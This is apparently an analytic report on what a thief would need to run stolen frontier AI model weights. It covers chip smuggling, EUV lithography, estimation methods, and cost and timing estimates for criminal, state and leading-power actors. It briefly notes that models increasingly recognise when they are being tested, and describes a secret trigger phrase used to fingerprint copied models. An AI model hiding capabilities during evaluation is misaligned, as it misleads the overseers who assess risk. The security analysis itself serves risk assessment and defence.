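By October 2026 the prototype had apparently still not produced a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. A Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, had shown a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, but commercial machines need about 500 watts. Two South Korean professors quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suspected that China was publicising such prototypes to get export controls lifted and attract funding.

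Estimates of when China will succeed range from 2028 to about 2041, partly because they refer to different milestones. The Chinese government's target for a working chip from the prototype is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues put EUV machines in large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. They start from ASML's history and adjust for differences. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale in 2019. If China needed the same 18 years, counted from early 2025, it would reach that point in 2043. But, as a former ASML engineer told Reuters, China isn't starting from zero, because it knows the method works.

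The suppliers are more pessimistic about China. *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss put the gap at about 15 years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV machines left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so either the gap isn't closing or the number is a rough estimate that nobody has revised. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how China's progress looks to governments and investors. Fouquet warned that cutting China off too strictly could push it to develop its own machines.

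China's progress on the previous generation of machines suggests that forecasts based on ASML's history could be too slow. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer several times. In June 2026 Low and colleagues expected China's own version to be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. A month later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture them, with plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Chinese machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, so the forecast could prove right. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so making 20 a year would replace less than half of its annual imports in that period.

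### What a smuggled chip still needs

Smugglers of finished chips don't need a factory to make them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and other places. At Dean's figure of $40,000 per chip, that would be about 4,000 chips. If they all arrived and worked, they could run about 200,000 agents on a model the size of Mistral Large 4, based on the earlier estimate of 590 chips for 30,000 agents.

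To run the chips, the buyer also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. The chips and the rest of their servers draw about 4 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat that a cooling system has to remove. An ordinary office building can't supply that much power or cooling, but a small data centre can. Nvidia's newest systems pack so many chips into one cabinet that they need liquid cooling, which older data centres often lack.

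A complete server comes with eight chips already connected to each other. Loose chips are less useful because they need compatible circuit boards. A model too large for one server also needs fast network equipment between servers. Software is a smaller problem, since anyone can download Nvidia's programming tools and free serving software.

Repairs are a continuing cost, because chips and their memory fail and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones. By 2025 several small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, so the lack of service from Nvidia raises costs without making the chips unusable. Lithography machines depend even more on their maker. Western governments could restrict the servicing of ASML machines that China bought legally, and The Straits Times mentions this threat as one reason Chinese chipmakers would welcome domestic machines.

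Smuggled chips are easy to use compared with Libya's centrifuges. Thousands of companies run the same chips and have published how they do it, and China has plenty of engineers with the experience. But smugglers can't easily provide enough chips. A delivery of 4,000 is useful for running a stolen model, but a leading developer uses hundreds of thousands for research and training.

### Where AI know-how fits

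Algorithmic insights lie somewhere between software and the skills of ASML's engineers. RAND followed its report on model weights with one on these insights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for which it consulted 20 experts. The insights it covers include new architectures, better ways of choosing training data, post-training methods, harnesses and tricks for running models cheaply.

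Some insights are small enough to explain in a few sentences, such as a new way of wording requests. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is also a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop said that something equally important could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are too large for anyone to memorise, such as a complete training system, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code.

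The same insight often exists in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a spy can break into a computer, copy the document or get someone to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider insights harder to protect than weights, which a developer can keep on a few well-guarded servers. Because the insight is spread out, a thief may also get only part of it. For example, the code may show which settings the developer chose but not how to choose them for a larger model.

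Insights are valuable because they reduce the compute needed to train a model. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. That amounts to a factor of nearly three each year:

*2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8*

A developer whose methods are one year out of date would therefore need about three times as much compute for the same result, and one two years behind would need eight times as much. If such a developer stole two years of insights and could apply them all, an $800 million training run would cost about $100 million. A criminal group with $1 million could only sell the same secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a real possibility.

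They illustrate the difference between insights and weights with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would not have had a model to use, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. The gain could have been very large, judging by how much better OpenAI's InstructGPT followed instructions after this training.

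How much good methods help depends on what the user already has, as DeepSeek shows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones after training with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of better methods. They also cite analysts who estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek developed many of these methods itself, so its case shows how much good methods can help a well-equipped laboratory, but not what a thief could do with them.

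It is less clear how much tacit knowledge protects AI insights than how much it protects lithography. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model within days, while an optics engineer may wait months for a mirror. A failed AI experiment also uses up some computing time, whereas a failed lithography experiment can damage a machine. But results on small models don't always hold for large ones, and someone who has already trained a frontier model knows which problems to expect. A company can gain this experience by hiring people who have it, as China did with ASML's staff.

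### Is a stolen model an exploit, a blueprint or a finished machine?

The cases can be compared by what their new owners had to add and how long they took to get a result.

| What people obtained | What they had to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Ransomware, which the attackers already had | Worldwide attack after four weeks |
| Three B-29 bombers | An aircraft industry, engines and guns | A copy flew about two years after Stalin's order |
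| Centrifuges and parts (Libya) | Skilled staff and some missing parts | No significant enrichment by the end of 2003 |
| Parts of ASML machines and ASML's former engineers | Optics, a light source, thousands of other engineers | EUV light in early 2025, no working chip by October 2026 |
| LLaMA's weights, with code that Meta had published | A computer, and new software for weak ones | Ran on a laptop eight days after the leak |

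LLaMA's eight days show that weights are more like a finished product than a blueprint. A blueprint shows how to make something, but making it is what takes time. Someone who steals weights doesn't have to repeat the training, and would need to reconstruct part of the design only if they didn't have the architecture.

Stolen model weights resemble a leaked exploit in that both can spread quickly and be copied at almost no cost. They differ in the compute they need, because EternalBlue ran on its victims' machines, while a frontier model needs at least a server full of expensive chips. Stolen weights also stay usable for longer than the comparison suggests, since the developer can't disable them with an update.

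A stolen model is most like a finished machine. The new owner has to install it, power it and find people who can operate it, but doesn't need to understand how its makers built it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly write that weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" and need no further research. "Immediate" is too strong for someone who has no chips, or who has to find serving faults like those Kimi K2's hosts had. For an established AI company, it may be only a slight exaggeration. Unlike a machine, a model doesn't wear out, though the chips it runs on do.

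The Gillis' argument has little bearing on how hard it would be to run a stolen model, because most of what they describe happens during design and manufacture, which a thief of weights can skip. It applies fully to stolen chip designs, and it also applies to a thief who wants to build the next model. Stealing weights reveals some of the developer's methods, but it doesn't provide the developer's training data, its staff or what it learned from failed experiments. A country that stole only the weights of one model would have to steal again when the next one came out, or do the research itself.

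## How is the barrier estimated?

Analysts can only estimate the integration barrier because they have no confirmed theft to study. They can use six methods, most of which measure only part of the barrier.

### Adding up costs and watching other people's installations

*Bottom-up costing* means listing everything the new owner needs and adding up the prices. RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens is a simple example. The method works well for chips, because their prices and speeds are public, but badly for problems nobody has met yet. For example, someone planning to run Kimi K2 on vLLM would have budgeted for chips and an engineer, but not for working out why most of the tool calls had disappeared.

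Even the price of a token is uncertain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The last two are both open-weight models, but their prices differ by a factor of 39. Chip rents could also rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek used in early 2025 may now be too low.

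Another common mistake is to include the cost of things an actor already has. RAND points out that a state with its own hacking teams and tools pays far less for one more attack than the $500,000 an analyst might estimate for buying or developing a way to break into the Chrome browser. Similarly, a national AI laboratory that takes in a stolen model has to pay for some of its engineers' time, but not for a new laboratory.

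*Observing newly released open-weight models* reveals problems that costing misses, because engineers have to install the model and get it running. It can underestimate the barrier, because companies that host open models have the developer's help, which a thief may lack. It can also overestimate the barrier, because those companies have to serve thousands of customers, which a thief may not need to do.

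### Simulated adversaries and trials with people

*Simulated adversaries* are researchers who take a model and try to get as much out of it as a thief would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result depends heavily on how much effort the researchers make. In a study by Lyptus Research that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take people 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens per task, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. A simulation with a small token budget would therefore have badly underestimated what a patient thief could do.

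Harnesses pose a similar problem. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that standard comparisons give models a simple loop and a command line, although developers train them in harnesses such as Claude Code. Judging by the harness comparisons, this difference may matter little for programming and more for other work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Researchers could then miss dangerous capabilities that a thief would find.

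Most simulations also begin with a model that already runs correctly. They can show what a harness, more training or a larger budget would add, but not how long it takes to build the serving stack.

*Controlled trials* compare people who have a model with people who don't, as the laboratory trial with novices did. They are the most direct way to measure what a model adds to human ability. But they take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear, and a trial with 150 people can be too small to detect a useful effect.

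A thief could already download good open-weight models, so a trial whose comparison group has only the internet will overstate what a stolen model adds. A trial could also measure the barrier itself by giving several teams of engineers the weights of an unfamiliar model and timing them, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Expert judgement and historical comparison

*Structured expert judgement* is useful when there is little data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used the Delphi method, in which nine cybersecurity experts made estimates individually, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. They agreed fairly well on probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the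 amount of damage, and the disagreement grew as the AI tasks they were asked to consider became harder. The integration barrier is the kind of thing experts estimate worst, because it consists mostly of quantities (months, chips, dollars) and the models in question are the most capable ones.

Murray and colleagues also had language models play the role of the experts. The models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often lower. The models' estimates were also more confident, especially about very capable AI, which is hard to justify when the human experts were so unsure.

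RAND's 32 experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for different attackers. They disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about weak ones. At least 22 of the 32 were security specialists, who may know how to break into a data centre but not how long it takes to deploy a model. The same is true of the security professionals Dean polled at workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, but that forecast doesn't cover what would happen after the theft.

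*Historical comparison*, the method of Gilli and Gilli, uses real projects, which include all the delays that planners forget. But analysts can get almost any answer by choosing the case. Comparing a stolen model to LLaMA gives an estimate of eight days, while comparing it to the B-29 gives about two years. People also hear more about spectacular successes and failures than about ordinary projects, and may never hear about thefts that worked.

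### Does any risk model include this step?

No published risk model seems to give a separate probability or cost for getting stolen weights to work, apart from RAND's cost per token. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come fairly close. They want AI companies to use the same thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and for hacking they base these on expected harm:

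*expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success*

They calculate this with and without AI for several kinds of attack, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by an *exposure factor*, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can buy access, and lower if the developer admits only selected customers. For open weights it can be higher than 1, because people can remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools.

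For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the exposure factor would have to be about 0.015 to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This means that selling access to everyone would add about $67 billion a year:

*$1 billion / 0.015 ≈ $67 billion*

The $67 billion figure is only illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the $67 billion would change in proportion.

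The integration barrier could be part of the exposure factor. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier steps worked. The same calculation can cover a thief who has to get chips, run the model correctly, connect a harness and find capable operators. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the thief has a 24% chance of completing all four (0.7<sup>4</sup>). If each has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 66%.

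Suppose that the thief is a group that would account for 5% of the added harm if it had the model. With a 24% chance of getting it to work, the expected harm is about $0.8 billion a year, and with a 66% chance it is about $2.2 billion. The barrier therefore decides whether this theft is above or below the $1 billion line. (The 5% and the chances for each step are invented.)

This calculation allows only one attempt at each step, but a thief who fails can try again. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of success at each step rises from 70% to 97%, and the chance of completing all four rises from 24% to about 90%. The barrier is then mainly the time and money needed for repeated attempts.

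Murray and colleagues' nine risk models don't have a separate step for integration either. They combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts by each, the chance of success and the damage. A high integration barrier would reduce the number of attackers who can use a stolen model. To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks a random value for each input from the range an expert considers likely, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible totals, in which more likely totals appear more often. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

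### What RAND's five levels describe

RAND's five security levels for model weights correspond to five levels of attacker, which it calls *operational capacity* categories. Dean lists them as follows.

| Level | Typical operation | Budget | Duration | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, or untargeted attacks | up to $1,000 | several days | not given |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | up to $10,000 | several weeks | not given |
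| 3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million | several months | about 10 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | up to $10 million | about a year | about 100 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 |

These budgets describe the theft of a model, not what each actor could spend on running it. An actor's ability to steal a model can be very different from its ability to use one. A disgruntled employee is at level 3 because of the access that comes with the job, but may own no AI chips. A rival AI company might be bad at stealing models but could run a stolen one within days. Anterola and colleagues made a separate scale for criminals who use AI against other victims, because RAND's categories describe people who attack AI companies.

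The two kinds of cost also differ considerably in size. The $1 million that a level 3 group might spend on a theft would rent an eight-chip server for about seven years.

### An estimate for three actors

The following estimate combines bottom-up costing with the experience of those who host open-weight models. It covers a criminal group, a middling state (one with competent engineers but no leading AI company) and a leading AI power. All three have the finished weights and know the architecture. A chip costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and an engineer or operator costs $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month.

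The size of the stolen model is uncertain, so there are three versions:

- **Small.** The model is like Mistral Large 4. One copy needs 8 chips, and each chip can serve about 50 agents.
- **Medium.** The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the size that the investor Tunguz gives for Moonshot's Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, one copy needs 24 chips. Each token takes ten times as much calculation as in the small model, so a chip serves about 5 agents. The factor of ten is an assumption and not a fact about Kimi K3.
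- **Large.** The model has 10 trillion active parameters. One copy needs 72 chips, and each agent needs about 4 chips.

The other assumptions depend on the actor. The ranges are in brackets.

| Assumption | Criminal group | Middling state | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and operators | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| Weeks to a first useful output | 4 (1 to 12) | 2 (1 to 8) | 1 (up to 4) |
| Months to use at scale | 3 (1 to 9) | 2 (1 to 6) | 1 (¼ to 3) |
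| Agents at scale | 100 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The time estimates for the leading power are the best supported. Microsoft corrected its version of gpt-oss within about ten days, and Anthropic took between 8 and 30 days to fix most of the faults in its own service. A month therefore seems reasonable for people who run large models professionally. The state may have to find or import chips and has fewer specialists. The estimates for the criminal group are mostly guesswork, since there is no good evidence on how quickly a small group can do this in secret.

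A first useful output is cheap for all of them. It costs the leading power about $25,000, the state $50,000 and the criminal group $100,000, based on a weekly cost of about $25,000 for three engineers and 24 chips.

For use at scale, the actor pays all its staff and rents enough chips for one copy until the model works properly. For the criminal group with the medium model, this comes to:

*3 people × 3 months × $25,000 + 24 chips × 90 days × $48 ≈ $330,000*

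It then rents the chips it needs for all its agents and keeps the same staff. With the medium model, the criminal group rents 24 chips, the state about 200 and the leading power 5,900.

| Cost | Criminal group | Middling state | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for use at scale | $330,000 ($87,000 to $1.6 million) | $820,000 ($390,000 to $2.9 million) | $2.5 million ($630,000 to $7.8 million) |
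| Three months of use at scale | $330,000 ($260,000 to $1.9 million) | $2.0 million ($1.2 million to $18 million) | $33 million ($10 million to $520 million) |
| Total | $660,000 ($350,000 to $3.5 million) | $2.8 million ($1.6 million to $21 million) | $36 million ($11 million to $530 million) |

The lowest figures combine the small model with the shortest time, and the highest combine the large model with the longest, so both extremes are unlikely. The leading power spends the most in total because it wants to run the most agents, but it spends the least per agent, about $1,200, compared with $2,800 for the state and $6,600 for the criminal group.

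To find out which input matters most, one can change a single assumption and leave the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Criminal group's total | Middling state's total | Leading AI power's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from small to large | $520,000 to $2.4 million | $2.0 million to $19 million | $13 million to $520 million |
| Months to use at scale, from fewest to most | $440,000 to $1.3 million | $2.4 million to $4.4 million | $34 million to $41 million |

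The model affects the cost more than any other input for all three actors, mainly through the amount of calculation it needs per token. For the leading power, it changes the total by a factor of about 40, while the integration time hardly changes it. Outsiders also know less about the model than about any other input.

A missing architecture would matter most for the smaller actors. Reconstructing it would add $750,000, at the earlier figure of 30 person-months. The criminal group's total would more than double, and its three engineers would need ten months to do the reconstruction. The leading power's total would rise by about 2%.

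The estimate leaves out the theft itself, the cost of keeping the project secret and the possibility that the group fails. It also assumes that good engineers will work for criminals at an ordinary salary, which probably makes the project look easier than it would be.

### How long does a stolen model stay ahead?

Time matters less for the cost than for what the actor gets in return. A stolen model gives its owner an advantage only until anyone can download an equally good one. For a model stolen on the day of its release:

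*useful period = time until an equal open model appears − integration time*

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. At that lag, a thief who needs one month to integrate a stolen closed model has three months of advantage over people using open-weight models. A thief who needs four months ends up with a working model but almost no advantage.

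The lag may be longer for hacking. AISI found that open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The table uses both figures with the integration times estimated above.

| Actor | Useful period with a four-month lag | The same, with the slowest integration | Useful period for hacking (lag of four to seven months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1 month | none | 1 to 4 months |
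| Middling state | 2 months | none | 2 to 5 months |
| Leading AI power | 3 months | 1 month | 3 to 6 months |

The criminal group would spend three months preparing, and for most of the following three months of use, it could have done equally well with a free model.

The date of the theft can matter as much as the speed of integration. A thief gains two months by taking a model two months before its release, and loses two by taking it two months after. Timing is difficult for intelligence agencies because their ordinary operations last about a year in RAND's scheme, and a model that was new at the start would be well out of date by the end. The agency therefore has to get into the company's systems first and then take whatever model is newest. If it stays there undetected, it might get a model still in training.

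### How reliable is the lag?

The lag measures how long open models took to catch up in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains one way to calculate it: take an open model's release date and subtract the date when a closed model first scored as high. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model would take to reach 60, which is what a thief who had just stolen Fable 5 would want to know.

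The average lag also hides large jumps in ability. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will soon repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A thief would probably try to steal a model like these, and might then keep an advantage for longer than the average lag.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a likely range of 148.4 to 159.3. A score of 151.6 puts it slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. At the bottom of the range it would be worse than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, and at the top it would be better than GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Errors in the scores probably affect many models in the same way, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but a difference of a few weeks is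 still too small to rely on.

Different measurements of the gap still give fairly similar results. Epoch AI's previous figure, from October 2025, was three months. For hacking, Lyptus Research found 5.7 months. AISI's figure had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer study, from 16 October 2026, that puts it at 6 to 7 months. The best open model in that study was GLM-5.3. This casts doubt on one security blogger's belief that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5 at hacking.

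In AISI's tests, the lag depended on the task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6, from February, at short hacking tasks. In long attacks on simulated networks, which are closer to what a criminal would want, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels of a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome.

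The current abilities of open models matter as much as the lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal does not need to steal a model to do this. Chips also become less of an obstacle with time. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year, so a criminal group willing to wait that long may not need a server either.

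### Who would want a stolen model?

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several motives for theft. Attackers might want to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons, sell it to a government, publish it because they think AI should be free, or get access to a model that the developer hasn't released. The post is informal and took him little more than an hour to write, but it contains a useful argument about money.

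Banerjee doubts that thieves could earn much from a stolen model. They could not easily sell access to it, because the developer has far more chips and can offer lower prices. Someone who bought the weights would learn the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. If free models are only a few months behind, the buyer would also get only a few months of advantage. He thinks that some governments might still pay $100 million or more. If free models were four months behind and a middling state needed two months to integrate the stolen model, it would have two months of advantage left, at $50 million a month. It would also have to trust a criminal's word that the file was genuine and that nobody else had bought it.

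A government that stole the model itself would take some risk if it published the model or openly sold access to it. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, and use the phrase to check whether someone else's model was a copy. An accusation of theft would harm the government's diplomatic relations, and the developer would tighten its security, which would make the next theft harder.

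The calculation changes if the model can speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a developer using an unreleased model that makes its research five times as fast. If a leading AI power stole the model and got the same speedup for three months, it would do 15 months of research and gain a year. It would keep the results after open models had caught up with the stolen one, so the useful period would understate the theft's value.

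A fivefold increase is hypothetical, and a thief might not achieve it even if the developer did. The thief would need chips to run the model's experiments as well as the model itself, and a shortage of chips holds DeepCent back in *AI 2027*. If the stolen model only doubled the speed of research, three months of use would produce six months of progress, a gain of three months. A criminal group or a state without its own AI research would gain nothing in this way, so a stolen model is probably worth most to the countries and companies that could most easily run it.
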